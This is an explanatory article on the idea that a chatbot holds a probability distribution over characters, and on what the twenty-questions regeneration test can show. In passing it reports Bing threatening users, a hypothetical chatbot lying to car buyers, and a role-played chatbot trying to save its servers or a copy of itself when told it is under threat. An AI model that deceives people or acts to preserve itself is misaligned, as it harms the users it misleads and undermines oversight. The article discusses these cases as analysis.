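# Superposition of characters and the twenty-questions argument about chatbots

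## What is the claim that a chatbot holds many characters at once?

The superposition of characters is a way of describing chatbots that run on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. On this description, no single settled personality produces a chatbot's text. At any point, many characters would fit the conversation so far, some far more probable than others, and each new line of dialogue changes their probabilities. The best-known statement of the idea is *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). The paper uses "superposition" to mean a probability distribution, with no quantum physics involved, and illustrates it with a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot never settles on the object it is supposed to be thinking of.

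The description of a chatbot as holding many characters at once follows from how a language model generates text, and most later disputes about it depend on some detail of that process.

### How a language model writes a reply

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers engineers set by training. It works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or emojis. Its input, called the context, is the sequence of tokens it receives at a given moment, including the conversation so far. Its output is a probability for every token that might come next. Shanahan and colleagues write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given the n tokens of the context. During training, the network processes an enormous amount of human writing, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts its numbers so that it gives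 a higher probability to the token that came next in the text.

The model itself only gives a probability for each possible next token. If the context ends "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". If it ends "For my birthday I would like a", the probability spreads over many tokens. The surrounding software produces text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and feeds the longer context back into the model to get probabilities for the next token. Only the drawn token carries over from one step to the next. A reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred draws, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn.

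Developers can adjust how random the draw is with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, so the most probable token is chosen more often, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 47, 33 and 19 per cent. The formula is undefined at 0, where software by convention takes the most probable token every time. In principle the same context then always gives the same reply, though tiny numerical differences between runs can still change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. Temperature affects only the draw, not the probabilities that the network produces.

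### From text predictor to chatbot

A network trained only to predict text is called a base model, and it is poor at conversation. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What's the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany, Italy and the UK, because lists of similar questions are common in its training text. Putting the question between the labels "User:" and "Assistant:" makes an answer the most probable continuation.

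Developers extend this trick into a dialogue prompt, which is hidden text that the software places before the conversation. Shanahan and colleagues describe a prompt that sets the scene as a play would, briefly describes the chatbot's part, and gives sample dialogue in which a name and a colon introduce each speaker. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes one such prompt from 2021 that contained fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant. The software then alternates between what the user types and what the model generates, and removes the speaker labels. The network is unchanged and still predicts how a document will continue, but the document is now a script in which one of the speakers is a helpful machine.

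Commercial developers also alter the network itself. In post-training, they run it on dialogues in the same format and adjust its numbers to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less so. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the replies guide the adjustments. ChatGPT and its competitors have all gone through some version of post-training. A base model can continue a text in almost any voice, but post-training pushes it strongly towards one. This leaves open whether a description of base models still holds for post-trained ones, a question that affects all later discussion of superposition.

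### Where the idea came from

The branching part of the idea is older than ChatGPT and grew out of experiments with fiction. In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) treated a language model as a generator of many worlds. Several tokens could come next at any point, and several more after each of those, so the possible continuations of a text form a tree. Ordinary sampling follows a single path through it. They built a writing tool on GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, that let authors explore other paths and assemble a nonlinear story.

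The tree of possible continuations has fewer likely branches than this suggests. Reynolds and McDonell point out that the most likely token often has more than 99 per cent of the probability, so many steps are nearly forced. But the small chances of picking a different token add up. If the most likely token had a 99 per cent chance at every step, sampling would pick it at all 100 steps of a 100-token reply only about 37 per cent of the time.

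They also separate ambiguity about the future from ambiguity about the present. Suppose a story opens with a woman who locks a letter in a drawer. What she does next is open, which is the ordinary sort of branching. Who she is and what the letter contains are also open to the reader, although they are presumably already settled within the story. She could be a spy, a blackmailer or a grieving widow. The 2023 claim about chatbots is mostly about this second sort of ambiguity, applied to the chatbot's own character.

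Shanahan and colleagues took the rest of their vocabulary from "Simulators", a September 2022 post on the forum LessWrong by a writer who uses the name Janus. The post proposes that a base model is best thought of as a simulator, and the people, machines and narrators in its text as simulacra. *Simulacrum* is an old word for a likeness, and this report uses the plainer word "character" instead. Janus compares the simulator to physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody says that the laws of physics got the answers wrong, even though everything the student did obeyed them. In the same way, a claim in generated text belongs to the character who makes it and shouldn't automatically be read as the network's opinion.

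*preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, an introduction to a book of Janus's articles, explains why a model would hold several characters instead of working out a single one from the text. In training, a base model learns to imitate whatever process produced the document in front of it, and the document rarely contains enough information to identify that process. A few lines of medical advice on a web forum might come from a nurse or from a bored teenager. A good predictor has to allow for both and weight each according to the evidence, because any more certainty than the evidence supports would make its predictions worse on average.

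*Role-play with large language models* brought these strands together for a wider readership. It appeared as a preprint in May 2023 and in *Nature* that November.

### One actor, or a spread of parts

Shanahan and colleagues offer two pictures of a chatbot and recommend moving between them. In the first and simpler one, the chatbot plays a part, as an actor does, and the dialogue prompt describes that part. Because the description is necessarily short, the conversation keeps adding to it and may eventually overwrite it, and a user can steer the chatbot, on purpose or by accident, into a role that its makers never intended. When Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023, users reported that it had threatened them and declared its love for them. On the role-play account, this happens because the training text is full of novels and screenplays in which the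 rejected lover and the rogue computer are stock figures. When a conversation starts to resemble such a story, the next line of that story becomes probable.

The authors think that comparing a chatbot to an actor is misleading in one respect. A human actor studies a character's history, likes and dislikes beforehand, and then performs that character. A chatbot, they write, "generates a distribution of characters, and refines that distribution as the dialogue progresses". This second picture is called superposition. In principle the distribution covers every character the model could portray, but only a tiny fraction have a probability noticeably above zero at any one time.

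The paper explains the narrowing in words, and it has the shape of an ordinary rule of probability, Bayes' rule:

P(character | context) ∝ P(character) × P(context | character)

The probability of a character after some dialogue depends on how probable the character was beforehand and how probable that dialogue would be if it came from that character. Suppose the prompt for a shop's chatbot leaves two candidates, a patient assistant at 90 per cent and a sarcastic one at 10. The patient one would make a certain cutting remark 2 times in 100, and the sarcastic one 40 times in 100. If sampling produces the remark, multiplying each character's initial probability by its chance of making the remark gives 0.018 and 0.04, so the patient assistant drops to about 31 per cent and the sarcastic one rises to about 69. The remark is now part of the context, which makes the next reply more likely to be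 sarcastic. One unlikely draw has made the sarcastic assistant the more probable character, without any step that looked like a decision to change character.

The model outputs a distribution over tokens, in which the probability of each possible next token is the average of the probabilities the characters would give it, weighted by how probable each character currently is. When all the likely characters would say the same thing, a user sees no sign that there is more than one. For example, the patient assistant and the sarcastic one would both answer "Paris" if asked for the capital of France.

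Shanahan and colleagues imagine a user who, in the course of a story, persuades a chatbot that it is under threat. The character begins to defend itself. It might try to save the computers that the model runs on, the process that serves all current users, only the one conversation, or a stored copy of that conversation for someone to restart later. The earlier dialogue may fit all of these possibilities, but as the chatbot says more, its statements rule some of them out.

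The final comparison is between the chatbot and an improvising performer. As in the first comparison, the performer plays a part and tries to stay consistent with what the audience has already seen, but an improviser has not learned the role in advance. An improviser who walks on as a doctor may find out ten minutes later that the doctor is afraid of blood, and has to stay consistent with that from then on.

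### What the authors leave open

Shanahan and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean to imply that there are many little people inside the network. They see no need to take a stand on whether a model represents characters internally, in superposition or in any other way. They want a vocabulary for describing behaviour that stays true to how the system works and does not treat it as a human being. The averaging rule above can describe a model's probabilities correctly whether or not anything in the network corresponds to the list of characters, and quite different lists can give the same probabilities for the next token. Finding out whether the network represents characters therefore requires examining its internals.

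They define the simulator as the base model together with the sampling loop and a user interface. They give it no beliefs, goals or agency of its own, and they do not suggest that it is a hidden person behind the characters. Users who "jailbreak" a chatbot, or talk it out of its restrictions, sometimes feel they have uncovered its true self. According to the paper, they have learned only that the base model can also produce nasty characters, as one would expect from a network trained on writing of every kind.

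The third limit, which readers overlook more often, is that the paper focuses on base models. It calls the effect of fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, a central part of post-training, "unclear", and allows that the distinction between simulator and characters may start to break down in models trained this way. It still treats role-play as a useful description of a fine-tuned chatbot's apparent wish to survive.

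The paper does not strictly limit the claim to base models. Its example in the game of twenty questions is ChatGPT, which had been through post-training. A later summary of a talk by Shanahan, the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How To Think About Large Language Models*, attributes a distribution of characters to any chatbot that runs on a language model, without mentioning base models in that passage. Others doubt that base and post-trained models behave enough alike for the claim to cover both. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) describes base models as prone to drift between voices and personalities, and finds the assistants that companies now sell much steadier in purpose. If that is right, the most important evidence for the claim about chatbots must come from post-trained models, and the original paper offers very little of it beyond the game.

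## How does the twenty-questions argument go?

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a person playing against a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The person is the guesser and starts by telling the chatbot to "think of an object without saying what it is". A human opponent would pick something, say a kettle, and answer every question with the kettle in mind. According to the paper, the chatbot picks nothing. It gives consistent answers, and makes up an object when the person asks what it was.

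Suppose a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot, and the only possible objects are a cat, an oak tree, a car, a bicycle, a kettle and a toaster. The user asks whether the object is alive, and the chatbot says no, which rules out the cat and the oak. It also says no when asked whether the object has wheels, which rules out the car and the bicycle. It says that the object gets hot in use, which is true of both the kettle and the toaster. The user gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot says "a kettle". The user then regenerates the reply, so the software discards it and samples a new one from the same conversation, and this time the chatbot says "a toaster".

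Shanahan and colleagues describe the objects that still fit at any point in the game as existing in superposition, and every answer shrinks the set a little. The set is an observer's way of keeping track, and the argument does not require the chatbot to hold any such list. Written out in steps, including one or two that the paper passes over quickly, the argument runs as follows:

1. The user tells the chatbot to think of an object and keep it secret.
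2. The chatbot answers each question consistently with its earlier answers.
3. The user gives up and asks for the object, and the chatbot names one that fits all the answers.
4. The user regenerates that reply, and the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits all the answers equally well.
5. If the chatbot had settled on an object at the start, regeneration would not have changed the object it named.
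6. So the chatbot had not settled on an object at the start.
7. A chatbot's character is related to its dialogue as the hidden object is related to the answers.
8. So the chatbot has not settled on a character either.

### The hidden object

Anyone with a regenerate button can test the conclusion about the object by checking whether the named object changes. Shanahan and colleagues present the game as a supposition and do not report having played it. They predict from the way sampling works that the chatbot "will sometimes name an entirely different object". Later papers have tested real models with the game. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), for example, adds a privileged user who can interrupt with a probe question. A later section covers what such tests found.

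The argument also needs the answers to be consistent. If the chatbot had said the object was alive and then named a toaster, a sceptic could call the toaster a slip and maintain that the chatbot had been thinking of a cat all along. When the kettle and the toaster both fit every answer, there is no reason in the conversation to treat either as a mistake. The user must also stop asking questions while more than one object still fits, because once only one does, a consistent chatbot will name it whether or not it chose anything at the start.

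A model can fail to keep its answers consistent. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark for conversations of several turns, has the model pick a secret word from a fixed list and then answer questions about the word's categories, such as whether it is a type of mammal. The model loses as soon as one answer contradicts the earlier ones, for example by saying yes to a category whose members it has already ruled out. The scoring checks only that the answers leave at least one possible word, not which word the model picked. A model that picked nothing but kept its answers compatible would win every game, so a high score is not evidence that the model picked a word.

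The paper defends the link between regeneration and choice in one sentence, saying that a chatbot that had really thought of an object could not produce the changed answer. This seems safe for a person. If someone has a kettle in mind and we could rewind the last ten seconds of the game, they would still have it in mind. The claim about the chatbot assumes that an early choice would survive the rewinding and control what the chatbot says when the user asks for the object. A changed or unchanged answer is probabilistic evidence, and the next section works out how strong it is.

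Regeneration can also help tell invention from error, according to the paper's discussion of false statements. If a chatbot is making something up, its regenerated answers will vary widely in meaning, but if it has wrong information from its training, they will barely vary. In the paper's example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup gives France as the current champions. By this standard the kettle is an invention. But the France example also shows that an answer can be the same every time without anyone having chosen it during the conversation.

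Repeating the same question also fails to expose a consistent liar. In one hypothetical example, a malicious seller has instructed a chatbot to overprice cars. It deceives one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each buyer already knows. Regenerating its reply to either buyer could produce the same lie each time. A person who played both buyers in separate conversations would catch it, because the lies would differ.

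### From the object to the character

The conclusion about characters depends on a comparison with the game. Shanahan and colleagues write that the secret object "is analogous to the role played by a dialogue agent", and that the chatbot never commits to a single role, just as it never commits to a single object. They describe no case in which a user regenerates a reply and gets a different character.

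A reader could accept everything about the kettle and the toaster and still reject the further claim that the assistant is undecided too. The most natural reading of the game is that one character, a polite and slightly evasive assistant, is playing throughout and bluffing about the object. It says "a kettle" in one reply and "a toaster" in the next, in the same tone. The argument therefore depends on the claim that whatever leaves the object open also leaves the character open. A later section examines how good that comparison is.

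In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) makes the claim about characters without mentioning twenty questions, basing it on the randomness of sampling instead. He argues that since many continuations are possible at each point, it is better to think of a chatbot as playing a set of characters that fit the conversation so far than as playing one character who was there from the start. This argument needs the possible continuations to differ in who is speaking, but random sampling guarantees only that the words could have been different. A colleague who could have answered "How was your weekend?" with either "Quiet" or "Too short" is still one person.

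The game seems to fill this gap, because a hidden object should stay the same however the player describes it. When the object changes from one reply to the next, more than the phrasing has changed. But the game shows this only for the object, and the paper offers no equally simple demonstration for the character.

### The footnote

The claim that the chatbot will not pick an object and stick to it has a footnote: "This shortcoming is easily overcome, of course." According to the footnote, the chatbot could record the object in an internal monologue hidden from the user, or in encoded form in the visible conversation.

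Both remedies work by changing the context. Suppose the chatbot moves each letter of "kettle" one place along the alphabet and opens the game with "I've thought of something. My sealed note reads *lfuumf*." The note is then in the context for every later reply. If the user asks for the object and regenerates the answer ten times, the model will probably say "kettle" each time, provided it can decode the note. The network and the sampling are unchanged. A hidden monologue would have the same effect, with the advantage that the user couldn't see the word.

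The footnote is an important qualification. The main text says that "the dialogue agent" will not commit to an object, as though this were true of any chatbot built on a language model. With the footnote, the claim covers only a bare chat, in which the visible conversation is the only record carried from one turn to the next and nothing in it names the object. The software around the model determines what goes into the context, so the same model could be uncommitted in one product and committed in another. A later section considers whether hidden notes give a chatbot a real commitment in practice.

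Shanahan and colleagues do not say whether the remedy would also work for characters. It should if the comparison between object and character holds, since a hidden note describing the character would then settle who was speaking. The dialogue prompt is already such a note, because it describes the part the model is to play. They would presumably answer that no prompt is long enough to settle this. A page about a helpful assistant still fits many different assistants, whereas the word "kettle" is enough to identify the object.

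In his 2024 paper, Shanahan writes that even a chatbot that can deliberate and use tools has no body, personal history or autobiographical memory, and so no self worth preserving. He similarly allows that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might make it more legitimate to speak of such a system's needs, desires and selfhood. But a paragraph later he claims, without that qualification, that chatbots play many characters at once.

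### How readers have used the game

Henry Farrell retold the game in *Large language models are cultural technologies*, an August 2025 essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter. In his version, the chatbot starts with a very large number of possible objects, which the questions reduce "until it fixes on a possible object in the final round". He leaves out the regeneration test, which provides the evidence that the choice is still open when the user asks for the answer. He also extends the superposition from characters to "characters, situations or approaches". He then says that a chatbot has no true self to reveal. His examples include Grok, a commercial chatbot that had been through post-training, but the passage he quotes in support is mainly about base models.

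Tom Stafford found the example in Farrell's essay and developed it further in *"Yes, and" mode. Understanding language models as improv*, which compares the chatbot to an improvising actor whose only duty is to stay consistent with the scene so far. His game ends when the user guesses the object and the chatbot confirms the guess. "Only then", he writes, does a correct answer exist. But a chatbot that had chosen the object at the start would also have confirmed the guess, so the user can't tell from this ending whether the object was chosen in advance. Stafford relies entirely on the account of how the model works, and he doesn't mention regeneration or the footnote.

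Stafford then extends the point from the hidden object to the whole machine: "so with everything else about the AI". Personality, intentions and true nature, he says, exist only in the performance. Shanahan and colleagues also decline to credit a chatbot with intentions of its own, but they argue for that separately and use the game only to support their conclusion about roles. Stafford's generalisation would require every feature of a chatbot to be as open as the hidden object, but he gives an exception in his own essay when he says that a chatbot asked for the capital of France is overwhelmingly likely to answer "Paris". Training settled that answer before the conversation began. The dispute is over whether training can settle a personality in the same way, and the game is not evidence either way.

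The physicist Eugenio Tufino turned the argument into a classroom exercise. *Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) describes a web application that plays a ten-question version of the game and lets students go back to any question and resample the answer. Its instructions tell the model that it is thinking of an object but deliberately don't name one. In the paper's example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash said that the object was man-made, then that it was relatively small, and the game ended with the user guessing a lamp. The user then went back and asked the size question 16 times with the same history, and the model said yes 14 times and no twice. When the user continued from one of the noes, the model said that the object carried people and had four wheels, and the game ended at a car.

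The branching is weaker evidence than the original test. Whether an object is "relatively small" is a matter of judgement, and a person firmly thinking of a floor lamp might say yes one day and no the next. Tufino himself observes that answers to vague questions fluctuate, while answers to clear ones, such as whether the object is man-made, are steadier. In the original test the user regenerates the name of the object, and a vague question can't explain a change from a kettle to a toaster. Tufino also says that the exercise lets students verify Shanahan's account of language models, but it can support only the part about the object.

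Tufino argues that a system that can invent a car to keep a conversation going can also invent a list of references or a physical law. When some students asked why the same models reliably solve textbook physics problems, he answered that the sampling is the same but the constraints differ. The instruction to think of an object allows thousands of continuations, while a well-posed mechanics problem allows hardly any. His lesson is therefore much narrower than Stafford's, since it predicts invention only where the context and the training leave the answer open.

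People in forum discussions also use the game to explain what it means for a language model to predict text. The network gives some probability to "kettle" and some to "toaster", and neither is the reply until the software draws one. This explanation stays close to the original paper and needs no claim about personality, but it treats two kinds of uncertainty as one. When a model predicts the next line of an old forum post, it is uncertain about a fact, because a particular person already wrote that line. When it plays twenty questions in a bare chat, there is no finished conversation to be uncertain about and, if Shanahan and colleagues are right, no chosen object either.

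## What can regenerating an answer show?

The twenty-questions argument contrasts a player who picks an object at the start of the game with one who makes it up at the end. A reader of the finished game can't tell which of them played it if the late choice fits all the earlier answers. With a chatbot, the regenerate button lets a user get a second answer to the same question from exactly the same point, which a human opponent can't offer.

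### Two players who produce the same games

Suppose the only possible objects are a dog, a cat, an eagle and a salmon. The early player picks one before the first question, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, and answers truthfully about it. The late player doesn't pick one. At each question, the late player considers the animals that still fit the earlier answers and says yes with a probability equal to the share of their combined probability that belongs to animals for which the answer is yes.

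The user asks, "Is it a mammal?" The early player says yes if it picked the dog or the cat, which has probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The late player also says yes with probability 0.7, because mammals make up that share of its total. When the user gives up and asks for the animal, the early player names the one it picked. The late player chooses between the animals that fit its answer, in their original proportions. After a yes, the probabilities are 4/7 for the dog and 3/7 for the cat, and after a no, they are 2/3 for the eagle and 1/3 for the salmon.

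| Game | Early player | Late player |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", then dog | 0.4 | 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4 |
| "Yes", then cat | 0.3 | 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 |
| "No", then eagle | 0.2 | 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 |
| "No", then salmon | 0.1 | 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 |

Neither player can produce any other game, so the two match exactly. They also match in longer games. Let S₀ be the set of all the objects, Sₖ the set that fits the first k answers, and P(Sₖ) the total probability of the objects in Sₖ. The late player gives the kth answer with probability P(Sₖ) / P(Sₖ₋₁). The product of these fractions over n answers is P(Sₙ), because the intermediate terms cancel and P(S₀) is 1. The late player then names an object x with probability P(x) / P(Sₙ), so the whole game has probability P(x). The early player produces the same game whenever the initial pick is x, which also has probability P(x). The result still holds if the user bases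 each question on the earlier answers, because both players give those answers equally often.

Probability theorists call this the principle of deferred decisions, and they mostly use it in the opposite direction, treating something already settled as though it were still open. McGregor's university lecture *Principle of Deferred Decisions & Stable Matchings* (2020) applies it to clock solitaire, a card game that the player wins only if the fourth king is the last of the 52 cards to turn up. The shuffle has already fixed the order of the cards, but the answer is the same if each card is instead chosen when the player turns it over, with every unseen card equally likely. The last card is then a king with probability 4/52, or 1/13.

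The two players are equivalent in what they say, but the late player has to do more work. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, point out that a player with a fixed object needs only one comparison per question, however long the game has lasted. A player without one must check every new answer against all the earlier ones. The ideal late player never contradicts itself, but a real chatbot may do this checking badly and give inconsistent answers.

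*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) considers a medical student who practises diagnosis on a chatbot playing a patient with a hidden illness. It warns that the exercise can be silently flawed because the chatbot doesn't hold on to one illness. But an ideal late player would give the student the same cases, equally often, as a patient whose illness was fixed from the start. The lack of commitment harms the student only if the chatbot falls short of that ideal, for instance by reporting symptoms that fit no illness.

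Baldelli and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to contradict the equivalence. They show that if a chatbot's replies depend only on the visible conversation, it cannot both leave the secret open in that conversation and stay consistent with a fixed secret. Suppose the dog and the cat both still fit, and the user asks whether the animal barks. The chatbot must say yes if the secret is the dog and no if it is the cat. But the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the chatbot's probability of saying yes is the same too, and it can't be both 1 and 0. The late player avoids this problem because it has no fixed secret. It says yes with probability 4/7, and a yes rules out the cat. So the theorem shows that such a chatbot can't follow a choice that varies from run to run while the text stays the same. By the argument above, someone reading the game need not notice this.

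### What a second reveal adds

In the earlier game, the player has confirmed that the animal is a mammal, and the user has asked what it was. The early player names the same animal each time the user regenerates the reply. The late player draws again each time, and may name the dog in one reply and the cat in another. Two of the late player's reveals differ with probability 2 × 4/7 × 3/7, or about 49 per cent, and five all agree with probability (4/7)⁵ + (3/7)⁵, or about 7.5 per cent.

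The ideal early player never gives a different answer, so a single difference rules it out. Five agreements are evidence for the early player, and the evidence is stronger the more evenly the late player's probabilities are split. If a user thought beforehand that the two kinds of player were equally likely, five agreements in this game would raise the probability of an early player to about 93 per cent.

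If the split between dog and cat is 97 to 3, the late player is just as uncommitted as before, but five reveals all agree about 86 per cent of the time. Five agreements therefore raise the probability of the early player from 50 per cent to only about 54. The user would need 99 reveals before the late player's chance of unbroken agreement fell below 5 per cent. Seeing "dog" five times in a row is thus very little evidence that the chatbot had a dog in mind, unless the user has some reason to think that other answers had a substantial chance of appearing.

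Lopsided splits are common enough to worry about. Huang and colleagues told models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was a particular number, running 200 separate trials for each number. At a temperature of 1, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 answered yes to 7 in 60.5 per cent of trials and never answered yes to 1 or 2. At a temperature of 0.1, it answered yes to 7 in 89.5 per cent.

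A low temperature can produce a lopsided split even when the network's own probabilities are fairly even. If the names "dog" and "cat" are each one token, a temperature of 0.1 turns probabilities of 4/7 and 3/7 into about 95 and 5 per cent, and five reveals then all agree about 76 per cent of the time. The late player is no more committed to an object than before. Users of chat products usually can't see the temperature, so they have one more reason to treat agreement with caution.

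### Regenerating, branching and restarting

The meaning of a result depends on where the user intervenes in the game. Regenerating resamples only the last reply. Branching copies the conversation at an earlier turn and continues the copies separately. Restarting opens a new conversation with the same instructions. The figures below are for the four animals, with the reveal regenerated after a yes to the mammal question.

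| Procedure | What the tries share | Two tries differ: early player | Two tries differ: late player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate the reveal | The whole game | 0% | 49% |
| Branch after the opening, then ask for the animal | The opening, in which the early player has already picked | 0% | 70% |
| Restart, then ask for the animal | The instructions only | 70% | 70% |

Branching early makes the test more sensitive. After the opening, no answer has ruled out any of the four animals, and five reveals from the late player agree only about 1.3 per cent of the time. Each further question tends to make the test less sensitive. Baldelli and colleagues branched their games after four turns for this reason, noting that a longer game would have left too few candidates to test against.

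After the yes to "Is it a mammal?", the user can also ask different questions in different branches, such as "Is it a dog?" in one and "Is it a cat?" in another. The early player says yes in exactly one branch. The late player says yes in both about 24.5 per cent of the time and no in both about 24.5 per cent of the time, so it gets caught in nearly half of all attempts.

Baldelli and colleagues ran a similar test. In one copy of the game they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in other copies they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate that fitted the game so far. The model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and denied the others. An ideal late player would pass the dog-and-cat version about 27 per cent of the time. With the 97 to 3 split, the same player would pass about 91 per cent of the time, so a pass on this test too can reflect a strong leaning rather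 than a choice.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a denser form of branching. After every turn, the experimenters copied the whole dialogue and asked the reveal question only in the copy. They set the answering model's temperature to 0 wherever the provider allowed it, so that randomness in its replies couldn't cause any change. A late player can still change its answer at temperature 0. At the opening of the four-animal game, the most probable name is the dog, at 0.4, but the most probable answer to "Is it a dog?" is no, at 0.6. A player who always gives the most probable reply would name the dog in the copy and answer no in the main game.

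Restarting the game is the procedure most likely to mislead, because it looks so much like regenerating an answer. A user who plays two games and gets a kettle in one and a toaster in the other learns nothing from the difference, since a person who plays twice doesn't think of a kettle both times either. The two players in the table differ across restarts equally often, whatever the list of objects. Secrets also vary between games when a chatbot's software records them. Baldelli and colleagues gave their systems a private memory, which is text that the model can read on later turns and the user cannot see. They report that the secrets still varied from run to run, with "Jazz" in one game of hangman and "Fuzzy" in another.

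For the same reason, the copies used in branching must start after the moment when an early player would have chosen. If the user copies the conversation before the chatbot has replied to "think of an animal", an early player could pick a different animal in each copy, just as if the game had been restarted.

Restarts can be used to check a player's answers against the rules of probability. Huang and colleagues prove that if a player fixes a number before the question arrives and reports it honestly, the probabilities of a yes to "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on must add up to 1. In the animal game, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A total far from 1 shows that the player either chose nothing beforehand or lied. A total of 1 does not show that the player had picked a number, because the ideal late player also reaches it. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at a temperature of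 1, the probabilities added up to 1.085, which is close to the required total. That result fits a late player who leans towards 7 as well as it fits a player who had picked a number.

### Could a chatbot think of an object and still change its answer?

Shanahan and colleagues write that differing reveals "could not be accounted for" if the chatbot had thought of an object at the start. This is correct for the ideal early player, since the table gives a zero. But a chatbot could also choose an object at the start and then fail to keep it until the reveal, or report it incorrectly. Differing reveals therefore show that the chatbot failed to choose, keep or correctly report an object, but not which.

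The model may have made a choice and then lost it. Many chatbots now write a reasoning trace, which is text for the model's own use, before the visible reply, and chat software commonly discards the trace when the turn ends. In November 2025 Baldelli and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to host a game of hangman. Gemini 3 displays a summary of its reasoning, and in the first turn the summary named GALAXY as the secret word. When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the model said no, and its reasoning now used the word JUNGLE. Both words have six letters, so the number of blanks would not have revealed the change to the user.

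That is one conversation, and the evidence comes from a summary of the trace, but it is a direct counterexample to the wording of the 2023 claim. If a trace that names GALAXY counts as thinking of a word, the model thought of a word at the start, and a user could still have got differing reveals at the end. A player who picks an animal, forgets it at once and improvises from then on produces the same numbers as the late player throughout, including the 49 per cent, so regeneration cannot distinguish a player who never chose from one who chose and forgot. Differing reveals do support the 2023 paper's more careful claim, that the chatbot will not select an object "and commit to it for the rest of the game", because they show that no choice still determined the replies when the user asked.

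Sampling can also produce the wrong answer when the chatbot has kept its choice, because the reveal is a random draw. If a model is somehow holding to the dog, and its reveal is "dog" 95 per cent of the time and "cat" the other 5 per cent, two reveals will differ 9.5 per cent of the time. A difference would then be about five times as likely from the late player as from this early player, which is good evidence for the late player but well short of proof.

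How often such slips happen depends on the task. In the preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, independent researcher Shkolnikov (2026) measured them in two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one experiment, he put a twenty-line equipment log into the context and asked yes-or-no questions about how many entries of some kind it contained. The sampled answer was sometimes false even when the model gave the true answer a higher probability. In most cases the sampling software had removed the less probable answer before the draw. When both answers remained, about one reply in five was false.

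At that rate, an early player who slipped one time in five would give differing reveals 32 per cent of the time, against 49 for the late player, so one difference would barely help tell them apart. But counting entries in a log is harder than reading out a note. When Shkolnikov wrote the secret choice into the context in plain words, the models gave it about 99.9 per cent of the answer probability, which means two reveals would differ only about once in 500 pairs. When the model can read the secret, slips are too rare to explain the differing reveals that Shanahan and colleagues predict.

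A harder case is a chatbot that says "dog" 95 times in 100 and "cat" the other 5. It may have chosen the dog earlier and sometimes give the wrong answer, or it may choose only at the reveal, with a 95% chance of picking the dog. More regenerations from the same conversation would only give a more precise estimate of that percentage. To tell the two apart, the user needs a second game with exactly the same words, which is possible if the user follows a script and the chatbot gives one-word replies. If the chatbot makes a choice in each game and keeps it, the reveals should cluster on the dog in some games and on the cat in others, although the text is identical.

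Shkolnikov's argument makes this test unnecessary in a chat with no hidden notes. Two games with the same text have the same probabilities for the next token, so any difference between their reveals first arises when the software samples the reply. In his version, the model had to answer the instruction to choose secretly with the single word DONE, so every game had the same transcript at that point, and none could contain a choice that another lacked. The argument holds however the answers split, even if the model says "dog" every time. It leaves open whether a leaning that is the same in every game should count as another kind of commitment.

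Someone who already knows that a product is a bare chat doesn't need to regenerate the answer, because the architecture rules out a choice that belongs to one particular run. For someone who doesn't know how the product works, seeing the chatbot reveal different objects when its answer is regenerated suggests that no hidden note is fixing the answer. Shanahan and colleagues use regeneration to demonstrate how the chatbot works, and it succeeds at that, but their argument rests mainly on their account of the software.

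The last complication is that the reveal question is itself new text. Shkolnikov points out that when the user asks "Which option did you choose?", the question joins the context and alters the model's state before it answers. A reply of "7" therefore shows what the model favours after reading the question, and its preferences may have been different just before. He uses the term *deferred commitment* for cases where a researcher takes the later report as proof of an earlier choice. He makes this criticism of *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, which treats each answer to its repeated question as a reading of the model's belief at that turn.

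The objection is weaker against regeneration than against branching. Two regenerated replies follow the same question, so the question can't explain why one says "dog" and the other "cat". It could still affect how often each appears. If a user asks, "All right, what was the weird animal?", the word "weird" may make the salmon more probable, so a split of 57 to 43 measured after the question need not have existed before it. With branching, a researcher asks "Is it a dog?" in one branch and "Is it a cat?" in another, so the contexts differ, and a tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests would produce a yes in both. Rewording the question helps, and Shkolnikov reports the same overall pattern across several neutral phrasings.

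## Is this superposition like the one in physics?

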